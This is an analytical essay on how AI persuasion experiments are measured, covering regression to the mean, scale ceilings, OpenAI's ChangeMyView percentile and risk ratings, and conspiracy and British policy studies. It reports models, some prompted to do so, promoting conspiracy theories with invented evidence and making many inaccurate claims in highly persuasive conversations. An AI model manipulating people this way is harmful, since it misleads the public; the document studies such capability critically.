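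The effect of the text also depended on starting attitude. The slope of the line relating attitude change to starting attitude differed among the five groups (interaction F(4,825) = 5.33, p < 0.001). Compared with the neutral text, the effect of the preference-trained model fell by 0.256 for each additional point of starting agreement, and GPT-4's fell by 0.157. The preference-trained model's decline could have occurred because people who already agreed had less room to move up. For GPT-4, a decline combined with an average effect near zero would mean that its texts raised agreement among people who started low and reduced it among people who started high.

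Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, even with a comparison group. People who have read a single sentence can easily repeat their first rating, including any error in it, while people who have read a full argument are more likely to think again and give a fresh answer. The neutral group's changes varied least from person to person, which fits this explanation.

Some of the published figures conflict, so it is also unclear which participants the models moved most. Dalmiere and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 beat the neutral text by 0.096, 0.127 and 0.151 among people with low, medium and high starting attitudes. These estimates don't fit an average difference of −0.002, and they rise with starting attitude, although the interaction coefficient implies that they should fall. The experiment gives some evidence that starting attitude mattered, but it doesn't reliably show how.

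### OpenAI's ChangeMyView percentile

OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view. OpenAI then had its models write their own replies to the posts. Human evaluators saw a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. From 3,000 evaluations, OpenAI calculated the probability that a randomly chosen model reply gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one, which it called the model's percentile relative to humans.

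The evaluators did not need to hold the opinion in the post, and OpenAI's description includes no question about their own views. The test therefore records no starting attitude or point shift and measures only perceived effectiveness.

In the first version of OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, a safety report from September 2024, GPT-3.5 scored 50.2%, the small reasoning model o1-mini 69.5%, GPT-4o 78.1% and o1-preview 81.8%. Both o1 figures are for versions with safety measures in place. If OpenAI divided the 3,000 evaluations evenly between the models and the human replies, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

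The scores later changed, even for models already released. In OpenAI's December *o1 System Card* (2024), GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 all score about 80–90%. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025) gives the same range for o3-mini. OpenAI attributes differences from the September results to newer versions of GPT-4o and o1-preview, which doesn't explain the rise for o1-mini. Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* puts GPT-3.5 at the 38th percentile and o1-mini at the 77th. GPT-3.5's score had fallen since September and o1-mini's had risen. A stronger set of human replies would have lowered both, so something else probably changed as well, such as the evaluators or the model versions.

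### Why the top of the percentile scale is hard to read

A percentile shows how often the model beats a human, but not by how much. Near the top of the scale, a large improvement in the replies raises the score only slightly. The table shows this for the simple case where human and model grades follow bell curves with the same spread.

| Percentile | Model's lead over the average human reply, in standard deviations |
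|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 0.74 |
| 80 | 1.19 |
| 90 | 1.81 |
| 95 | 2.33 |
| 99 | 3.29 |

Going from the 95th to the 99th percentile takes an improvement of 0.68 standard deviations, about as much as going from the 50th to the 75th.

Real grades from 1 to 5 also have a ceiling. OpenAI treats a score above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman, but no model could reach that level if 12% of the human replies got a 5. A model that always got a 5 would beat 88% of the human replies and tie with the rest, which would put it at the 88th percentile, or the 94th if each tie counts as half a win. OpenAI doesn't specify in its reports how it counted ties.

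The score also depends on which humans the model is compared with. Under the same assumptions as in the table, a model at the 80th percentile among average repliers would score 69% if the human replies were half a standard deviation better, and 41% if they were 1.5 standard deviations better. OpenAI picked persuasive replies for its comparison, so its models might have scored higher against all replies on the forum. They might have scored much lower against professional campaigners.

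### From percentile to risk level

OpenAI used the test to assign risk levels that it had defined in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further:

| Level | How persuasive the model's content can be |
|---|---|
| Low | As a low-quality article |
| Medium | As typical human-written content, such as an op-ed, or a conversation with a random person |
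| High | As a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Enough to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

Under this policy, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower after safety measures, and could continue developing it only if the risk was High or lower. OpenAI therefore could not have released a model that was still rated High for persuasion.

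OpenAI rated o1-preview, o1-mini, o1 and o3-mini Medium because they wrote about as persuasively as humans on the same topics but didn't outperform top human writers. It published no rule for converting a percentile into a level. Even a score at the 95th percentile would not have determined the level, because beating 95% of replies on a Reddit forum is very different from influencing a whole country. The level High refers to effects on an audience, which the evaluators' grades don't measure.

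The ratings also drew on other tests, including two simulated games called MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. In another test, people chose the more persuasive of two short political posts, one from the tested model and one from GPT-4o. OpenAI reported in December 2024 that o1, without safety measures, won 47.1% of these comparisons. In the o3-mini report, o1 won 53.3%, which made it slightly more persuasive than GPT-4o instead of slightly less. Both reports describe the opponent as the latest GPT-4o in production, so o1 may have faced different versions.

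### Why OpenAI stopped rating persuasion

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Under the new version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests "tracked categories" of capability before major releases. A capability must meet five criteria to be tracked: its risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion risks don't fit the criteria, without specifying which ones they fail, and said that many of these risks need solutions at the level of society. It also dropped the levels Low and Medium for all categories, because they had played no operational role.

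OpenAI did not cite a test result or a flaw in the percentile as a reason for the change. The change therefore doesn't show that its models had become less persuasive, or that OpenAI considered them harmless. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider societal and regulatory issue, or as a matter for its usage rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was not even among the "research categories", the new list of risks that OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track. He had considered its inclusion a strength of the first version.

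Later experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute, summarised in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, used the standard design with a control group, which avoids the main weakness of both companies' tests.

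## Conspiracy beliefs: what happens when participants are chosen by their starting belief

Anthropic accepted readers whatever they thought of a claim. Researchers who study conspiracy theories can't do that, because a model can only talk someone out of a theory that the person believes. So they first ask people to rate a theory and keep those who rate it high enough. Choosing people this way leads to regression to the mean.

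### Why a selected group moves back

Francis Galton found over a century ago that tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than they are, and short parents have children who are taller. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* describes this finding and lists random measurement error as one cause of regression to the mean.

We can think of a rating as a settled view plus some noise, such as a passing mood or a careless movement of the slider. Suppose the population's average rating is 40 and a study selects the people who answered 75. Some of them have a settled view of 65 and erred upwards by 10, and others have a settled view of 85 and erred downwards by 10. More people have a settled view of 65 because it is closer to the population average, so upward errors are more common in the group. When the group answers again, the new errors average out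 to zero, so the group's average falls.

Let μ be the population mean and r the correlation between two ratings by people whom nobody tries to persuade. If both ratings have the same mean and variance and are linearly related, someone who first answers x will on average answer μ + r(x − μ) the second time. Subtracting x gives the expected change without persuasion:

expected change = (1 − r)(μ − x)

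With μ = 40, r = 0.8 and x = 75, the expected second rating is 40 + 0.8 × 35 = 68, a fall of 7 points. People chosen for a first rating of 5 would rise by 7 points on average, for the same reason.

Most studies keep only participants who score above a threshold, which has the same effect. If ratings follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 25, those who score at least 50 will average about 67, and on retest they would average about 61. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* describes this problem in medicine, where it can arise when a trial admits only patients above a cut-off or when researchers later divide patients into subgroups by score.

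### Arguing with believers

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each answer in one sentence, and participants rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who had named an actual conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or above.

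Researchers then randomly assigned about 60% of participants to a conversation in which the model argued against their theory. The rest had a control conversation about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better. Both types of conversation lasted three rounds, and afterwards everyone rated their sentence again.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
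| Fall in belief beyond the control group, in points | 16.8 | 12.3 |
| 95% confidence interval | 13.8 to 19.7 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
| Fall as a percentage of starting belief, persuaded group | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall as a percentage of starting belief, control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |

In the first experiment, 27.4% of the persuaded group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect was still present two months later.

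These figures come from the original article, and their exact values are not fully reliable. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published in *Science* in June 2026, the screening rules described in the article did not match those in the published analysis, and a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 the researchers released a corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. It has 2,044 people with complete ratings, compared with the 2,190 mentioned in the original abstract, and the average reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

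The original team has also repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), the model argued with 336 believers, whose average belief fell 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. Among 203 believers who had a control conversation, average belief fell 1.4 points.

### What the control conversation removes

The control group's fall of 1.4 points is much smaller than the 7 points in the invented example, probably because participants chose their own theory. Their scores regress toward the average among everyone who rates a theory they have just named, which is far higher than the public's average belief in any one theory. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, only 126 of the 1,167 people who had named a genuine conspiracy theory rated it below 50, so excluding them left little room for regression.

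Without a control group, researchers would have to estimate the regression from the formula. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, a review of health research, found eight papers that propose such corrections. The estimate depends on the population mean and the correlation, which are difficult to choose. For believers who start at 80.5, a mean of 75 and a correlation of 0.9 give an expected fall of 0.6 points, while a mean of 60 and a correlation of 0.7 give 6.2. Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, suggest trying a range of means when the true one is unknown. This is sensible if the data have already been collected, but a control group gives a direct estimate.

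A control group only helps if researchers use it in every comparison. In the first 2024 experiment, for example, participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation, and the model had not discussed most of those theories with them.

| Theories included | Change, persuaded group | Change, control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | −3.05 | +1.64 | −4.69 |
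| Only those the participant had rated above 50 | −9.39 | −3.32 | −6.07 |

In the persuaded group alone, the conversation's spillover effect seems three times as large for theories that people already believed. Subtracting the control group's change reduces the ratio to 1.3. The control group's figures also show the effect of selection. After chats about cats and firefighters, the same people's average rating rose across all 15 theories but fell for the ones they had rated highly. The selected theories started roughly 40 points above the average for all 15, so with a correlation of 0.87 the formula gives about the 5-point gap observed between the two control changes.

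The same thing happens when researchers divide people by starting belief. In this invented example, the population mean is 80, r is 0.8, and the model lowers everyone's belief by exactly 12 points:

| Starting belief | Expected change without persuasion | Recorded change with persuasion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | +5 | −7 | −12 |
| 75 | +1 | −11 | −12 |
| 95 | −3 | −15 | −12 |

The recorded changes make the strongest believers look twice as easy to persuade as the weakest, even though the model affected everyone equally. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) report in *Dialogues on Democracy* that among Republicans who believed there was fraud in the 2020 US election, those with the strongest initial beliefs showed the largest decreases. This is evidence that strong believers are more persuadable only if their decrease is still larger after each group is compared with control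 participants who started at the same level.

The conspiracy experiments that made this comparison had mixed results. In the 2024 data, the difference between the persuaded and control groups varied with starting belief along a slightly U-shaped curve (p = 0.022). In the GPT-5.2 experiment, it didn't vary detectably. The estimated change was 0.86 points per standard deviation of starting belief, with a 95% interval from about 4 points in the same direction to 2 in the opposite direction.

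### What it leaves in

Random assignment balances the groups at the start, but dropouts can unbalance them. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, 5.1% of those assigned to the persuasive conversation dropped out before the second rating, compared with 2.4% of the control group. If the people who left were the ones the model annoyed most, the recorded effect is too large. Costello and colleagues still found an effect of 12.5 points when they assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind, so dropouts can't explain much of the effect.

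A lower rating can also be ambiguous, even with a control group. The sentence that participants rated often included their own evidence, so someone who learned that a particular photograph was fake could lower their rating and still believe the theory. An earlier experiment in *Just the Facts*, with 1,290 believers and an older GPT-4 model, tested this by leaving the participant's evidence out of the sentence. Belief fell by 13.3 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version, so the result doesn't seem to come from participants rejecting only their evidence. When participants gave their first rating before elaborating on their evidence, the fall was 10.3 points, close to the standard version.

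Demand characteristics could be a bigger problem. When participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points. If people were mainly trying to please the researchers, one might expect this warning to produce a larger drop than the standard version did. But participants in the standard version could probably guess the aim too once the model began to argue, so the test isn't conclusive. For all these variants, the experiment could reliably detect a difference from the standard version only if it was at least about 6 or 7 points.

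That experiment had no untreated group, which matters more for ratios than for differences. When the model had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points, so the version with facts appears 2.9 times as effective. If 1.4 points of each fall would have happened anyway, as in the later experiment, the ratio rises to about 4, while the difference remains 7.1 points.

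### "Reduced belief by 20%"

The best-known figure from the 2024 study is the average fall in belief, as a percentage of starting belief. This average doesn't show how many people changed their minds, though it is easy to misread as meaning that one believer in five gave up the theory.

The share who ended below the midpoint gives some idea of how many changed sides, but it includes someone who moves from 50 to 49 and leaves out someone who falls from 100 to 55. The article describes the 27.4% as having become uncertain, but 50 is the answer labelled "uncertain", so they had moved to the side of the scale that leans towards "false". *Just the Facts* counted only people who had started above 50. By that count, 23.1% crossed the midpoint after arguing with GPT-5.2, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

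When a model argues belief down towards 0, the percentage reduction is the same as the share of headroom gained. Like any relative change, it depends on which way the question is worded. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9, a reduction of 18%. If participants had instead rated the statement that their theory is false, and each answer had been 100 minus the original, agreement would have risen by the same 14.6 points, from 19.5 to 34.1, an increase of 75%.

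### Recruiting people who are unsure

Believers' ratings of a conspiracy theory can fall much further than they can rise, so researchers can't use believers alone to test whether a model is as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Believers and sceptics also differ in many other ways, so comparing debunking among believers with promotion among sceptics wouldn't solve the problem.

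In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) therefore ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about. Only those whose rating was strictly between 25 and 75 could take part. The average rating in the first experiment was 55, which left 55 points of room to fall and 45 to rise. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a model that argued for or against the theory, so both directions were tested on the same kind of people.

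The prompts in the first, second and fourth experiments explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence. In the third, the model had to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Experiment and model | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| 2. Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| 3. Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
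| 4. Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| 4. Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| 4. Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the rise and the fall did not differ significantly. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues conclude that the models were not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the standard version argued for conspiracy theories just as readily.

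The paper reports the first row as a 25% rise and a 22% fall, dividing both changes by the starting belief. The starting belief is the headroom for a fall, but the headroom for a rise is the distance from the starting belief to 100. As shares of headroom, the two effects are less even. The model that argued for the theory moved belief through 13.6 / 45 = 30% of the headroom, and the model that argued against it moved belief through 12.1 / 55 = 22%.

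None of these experiments had a control group, which also weakens the design. The reason given was that earlier control conversations had produced almost no change. But those participants were believers with an average rating of about 80, and regression to the mean depends on how researchers choose participants. Uncertain people's ratings might drift in a different direction or by a different amount.

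Suppose that uncertain people's belief would have fallen by 3 points without any persuasion. In the first experiment, the model that argued for the theory would then have raised belief by 16.6 points, and the one that argued against it would have lowered belief by only 9.1. Two effects that looked nearly equal would now clearly favour promoting conspiracies, whereas an upward drift of 3 points would make debunking the stronger effect. The 25.7-point gap between the two groups is the same in every case, because both groups would have drifted equally. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the side the model takes has a large effect on people's belief, but weaker evidence that the model is equally effective in both directions.

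### Large changes of mind

Debunking and promotion had similar average effects, but debunking more often produced large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7% in the group where the model promoted the theory. Promotion more often produced small changes. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that promotion convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking convinced a smaller number to abandon a theory more completely. Debunking also produced more large changes in the fourth experiment.

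Some of this difference could be a ceiling effect. A participant must start at 40 or above to fall by 40 points, and at 60 or below to rise by 40. The reported effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 11 points around the average of 55. If starting ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about 90% of participants had room for a 40-point fall and about two thirds had room for a 40-point rise. Counting only participants with room to move that far, the rates become about 18% for debunking and 10% for promotion. This leaves a smaller gap, but the correction ignores how hard it may be to move someone from 60 all the way to 100.

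Debunking and promotion differed more in their effect on what people would post online than in their effect on belief. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. The proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after debunking. It rose by 8.8 points after promotion by Claude Opus 4.6, which was not quite statistically significant, even though Claude changed belief more when promoting the theory than when debunking it. A score based on belief would not show this difference.

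### Requiring the model to be accurate

Telling GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, while the fall in belief from debunking stayed about the same. The missing control group matters less for this result, because any drift should have been similar with and without the instruction if the separately recruited samples were comparable.

An automated fact-checker rated 22.8% of the standard model's claims in favour of conspiracy theories as false. With the accuracy instruction, the share dropped to 5.9%. The model also failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Once it began presenting accurate information, it often argued against the theory instead, and participants' belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations.

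Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute the smaller rise largely to the conversations in which the model didn't comply, but their figures suggest that weaker persuasion in the other conversations mattered at least as much. When the model complied, its effect was 64% of the standard model's, or roughly 7.6 points. This weaker effect accounts for about 4 of the 7 points lost, and the non-compliant conversations for the other 3. The remaining effect also means that a model can promote a conspiracy theory with mostly true statements, by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context.

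GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without the instruction. It complied in only 21.4% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory and argued against the theory in 62.5%. Belief in this group fell by 14.0 points. This shift doesn't measure how well GPT-5.2 could promote conspiracy theories if it tried, because the score depends on both a model's ability to persuade and its willingness to do so.

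### Can one compare believers with uncertain people?

The table compares the GPT-5.2 experiment on believers with the first experiment on uncertain people. Both groups had debunking conversations, which raises the question of whose beliefs are easier to change.

| | Believers | Uncertain people |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting belief | 80.5 | 55 |
| Fall in points | 13.2 beyond the control group | 12.1, with no control group |
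| Fall as a percentage of starting belief | 16% | 22% |
| Standard deviation of starting belief | about 15 | about 11 |
| Fall in standard deviations | 0.88 | 1.06 |

The effect is slightly larger for believers in points, but larger for uncertain people on the other two scores. Effects in standard deviations are especially hard to compare, because the recruitment rules determine much of the spread. Keeping only people between 25 and 75 makes their starting ratings more alike, so the same fall looks larger in standard deviations. In a sample with a standard deviation of 25, a fall of 12 points would be about 0.5 standard deviations. Even within one experiment, the score depends on which standard deviation is used. In the GPT-4 experiment from *Just the Facts*, the standard deviation was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it, because recruitment had restricted only the first rating.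 The fall of 10.9 points is 0.70 standard deviations when divided by the first figure, and 0.54 when divided by the average of the two, which is the method the paper uses.

The two experiments also used different models, and only the model that argued with uncertain people was allowed to invent evidence. The participants came from different survey companies too, which may matter as much as their starting beliefs. The uncertain people were recruited through Cint, a marketplace formerly called Lucid, whose participants are relatively inattentive. When the 2024 researchers repeated their experiment on believers recruited through Lucid, the effect was 11.0 points, compared with 16.8 and 12.3 in the main experiments.

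The similar point shifts therefore don't show that starting belief makes no difference. To test whether it does, researchers would need to recruit people from across the belief scale for one experiment, have the same model argue with them, and include a control group at every level of starting belief.

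## Conversations on British policy issues: starting opinion and the ceiling

In two large British studies, people from across the opinion scale talked about politics with AI models, while a comparison group had no persuasive conversation. These studies come close to the experiment that research on conspiracy theories still lacks. In the 2025 study, the models moved people who initially disagreed much further than the average participant. In the 2026 study, AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who started with low agreement than among those who already agreed. Opponents may be easier to persuade, or supporters may have had less room to move on the scale. Judging between these explanations requires knowing how much the end of a scale can reduce the measured shift.

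### How the end of a scale shortens a shift

Suppose people's true opinions can fall outside the 0 to 100 scale. Someone whose true opinion is 115 answers 100, and someone at −10 answers 0. True opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, and a conversation raises each one by exactly 10 points. The table shows what researchers would record.

| True mean before | Recorded mean before | Recorded mean after | Recorded shift | Share answering 100, before and after | Share of headroom gained |
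|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 19.2 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 0% and 0% | 10% |
| 50 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 9.5 | 2% and 5% | 19% |
| 70 | 68.6 | 77.0 | 8.4 | 12% and 21% | 27% |
| 85 | 80.8 | 87.3 | 6.5 | 27% and 42% | 34% |

A rise in true opinion only shows up in people whose true opinion lies between 0 and 100. The recorded shift is therefore 10 points multiplied by the average share of people inside the scale while the mean climbs from its old value to its new one. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and the mean rises from μ to μ + 10, then

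recorded shift = ∫ [Φ((100 − m)/25) − Φ(−m/25)] dm, with m running from μ to μ + 10.

With a starting mean of 50, the share inside the scale falls only from 95% to 94%, which gives 9.5 points. With a starting mean of 85, the share falls from 73% to 58%, which gives 6.5 points.

The first row loses 2 points even though the model argues upwards, away from the floor, because someone whose true opinion rises from −12 to −2 answers 0 both times. So a score can also be too low when the audience strongly disagrees.

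Dividing by headroom doesn't correct for this kind of ceiling. The true effect is the same in every row, but the share of headroom gained (last column) more than triples from the first row to the last. The point shift understates the effect on a popular issue, while the headroom score makes it look largest there.

When two models argue the same issue with similar audiences, a ceiling narrows the gap between their recorded shifts but keeps their order, provided each model moves everyone by the same amount. If the true mean starting opinion is 85, true shifts of 10 and 15 points are recorded as 6.5 and 9.2. The order can reverse if the models argue different issues. A true shift of 12 points on an issue with a mean of 85 would be recorded as 7.7, less than the 8.5 recorded for a true shift of 9 points on an issue with a mean of 50.

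### The average participant and the initial opponent

In the 2025 study that illustrated the standard design, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They took the first ten positions from YouGov polls, balancing left-leaning and right-leaning positions and choosing ones with moderate public support so that few answers would start near either end of the scale. The other 697 came from YouGov's list of topics and from positions that GPT-4o wrote. They filtered these for relevance and clear wording, but moderate support was not among the criteria they describe. The most advanced models therefore argued about many issues that nobody had screened for headroom.

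The comparison between those models is still fair, because random assignment gave each of them a similar mix of issues and people. Relative to the comparison group, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.76 points on the 0–100 scale, GPT-4.5 by 10.51, Grok-3 by 9.05 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 8.62. Much newer models have since replaced all four.

The effect averaged 9.4 points across all the models and set-ups, and 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed with the position. The table compares this difference with the effects of changing the model or its instructions.

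| Change | Effect on the score, in points |
|---|---|
| Count only participants who initially disagreed | +5.8 |
| Use the March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| Let a second model pick the reply it predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 |
| Tell the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Train the model with ten times as much computation | +1.6 |
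| Give the model information about the participant | +0.4 |

Only the change in the first row leaves the model itself unchanged, and it has the largest effect. If Grok-3's effect were larger among opponents by the same ratio as the overall average, it would be about 14.6 points. A developer who reported that figure would appear to have a more persuasive model than GPT-4o, which scored 11.76, although Grok-3 was 2.7 points behind GPT-4o when both were measured on everyone.

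The two averages also imply that participants who didn't initially disagree moved less than those who did. They shifted by about 5.5 points if 40% of the sample initially disagreed, or by about 3.6 points if half did. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the difference, because opponents in the comparison group would drift upwards too.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt and training. They trained a statistical model to predict the average attitude change in each experimental condition, used it to pick the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasive effect, and measured the actual effect in those conversations. To avoid inflating the result, they predicted each conversation's effect using a version of the statistical model fitted without that conversation. The effect was 15.9 points on average and 26.5 among initial opponents.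 The accepted manuscript of the later journal version gives 26.1 for the opponents, but still describes this as 74.3% above 15.2, which fits 26.5 better.

The combined set-up increased the effect by 69% overall and by 74% among opponents. The percentage increase among other participants must therefore have been smaller, at about 60% if they made up three fifths of the sample or 47% if they made up half. A ceiling would produce this pattern, because a stronger persuader moves more supporters to the end of the scale. But with only 500 conversations, a few points of sampling error among the opponents could remove the difference.

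The most persuasive conversations also contained many factual claims. In the combined set-up, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6 across the study. About 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% across the study. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the false claims made the AI more persuasive. When they told a model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

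### A ceiling in the models and not in the scale

*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, reported a different kind of "ceiling". In its experiment, 24 models wrote messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues. The 25,982 participants read one message or none, then answered four opinion questions on a scale from 0 to 100. They did not answer these questions beforehand, so the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge instead of starting attitude.

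A model of average size in the sample moved people by 5.77 points. The effect grew by about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in model size (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of size). Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the largest models in the test, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

Hackenburg and colleagues then asked why larger models were more persuasive. They gave each message one point for readable English, one for staying on the topic and one for arguing the assigned side. They estimated that models averaging 2 points or fewer had no persuasive effect. Once they adjusted for this score, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The largest models already got all 3 points every time, so the researchers concluded that making models larger would not make short messages much more persuasive.

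This result reflects a limit in the models' ability to produce a usable message, which the small ones often failed to do. The end of the opinion scale can't explain it, because the ten issues came from an earlier study in which the average Democrat and the average Republican both held fairly moderate views. When the mean is near 50, the end of the scale reduces a 10-point shift by only about a twentieth.

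However, the three-point score also has a ceiling, because a dull argument and a brilliant one both earn 3 points if they are readable, relevant and argue for the intended side. The largest models could therefore score perfectly even if better messages were possible. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the analysis is only suggestive, since they did not assign model size or message quality at random.

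The later British study found that persuasion could still increase considerably when the format changed from a message to a conversation. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and talking with GPT-4o added another 2.9. For GPT-4.5, the message moved them by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6.

### AI against canvassers and debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with increasingly skilled people. Three of its experiments tested opinions on British policy, using ten positions. A fourth, on donations, belongs with the other studies of behaviour. Participants rated their agreement, exchanged messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or one of several models, which included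 Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited four groups of human persuaders:

- **Random laypeople** were 132 online workers, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth.
- **Selected laypeople** were 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.
- **Professional canvassers** came from a British fundraising firm and had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.
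- **Elite debaters** had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
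| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |

The AI's lead over the debaters was 4.6 points, or 6.0 when the researchers compared them only with AI conversations from the same experiment. Forty-three debaters then returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, the AI still led them by 4.1 points. Of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders, none was above the AI average.

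AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, and tied with them, only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' message length and speed. It normally sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With those limits, it also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The result therefore applies to text chat, where typing speed matters, and may not carry over to spoken debate.

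The leads in the table are averages over people with very different starting attitudes. The regression behind them adjusts for starting attitude, but it assumes each group of persuaders has the same effect on someone who starts at 20 as on someone who starts at 90. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested separately whether AI's lead varied with 14 characteristics of the participants. It clearly varied with two, starting attitude and knowledge of the issue. AI led by 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of starting attitude, among fairly sceptical people, and by 3.7 at the 75th. Its lead also fell with knowledge, from 7.0 points at the 25th percentile to 5.4 at the 75th.

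### Less room, or people who are harder to move?

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the lead may be smaller among people who already agreed partly because they had less room to change. The mechanical model from the start of this section shows roughly how much of the difference this could explain.

Suppose that AI's true lead is 8.7 points at every starting attitude, that human persuaders raise true opinion by 8 points, and that the true final opinions of people with the same starting attitude have a standard deviation of 20. Among people who start at 75, the scale's upper limit of 100 would reduce the recorded lead to about 6.4. The recorded lead would fall to 3.7 among people who start at about 91. The limit could therefore explain the whole decline only if a quarter of participants started at roughly 91 or above. That seems unlikely for positions the debaters chose because they expected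 to argue them persuasively, although a popular position can still be easy to argue.

"Less room" could also mean that each step gets harder as people approach full agreement, so that every persuader closes a fixed share of the remaining distance. If the two percentiles corresponded to starting attitudes of 35 and 72, AI's lead would be 8.7 / 65 = 13% of the remaining distance at the lower one and 3.7 / 28 = 13% at the upper one. Proportional shrinkage would then explain the whole fall in AI's lead without anyone reaching 100. But this explanation isn't only about the scale, because it also assumes that people who mostly agree are harder to move. Someone who believed in a real difference between supporters and opponents would say that too.

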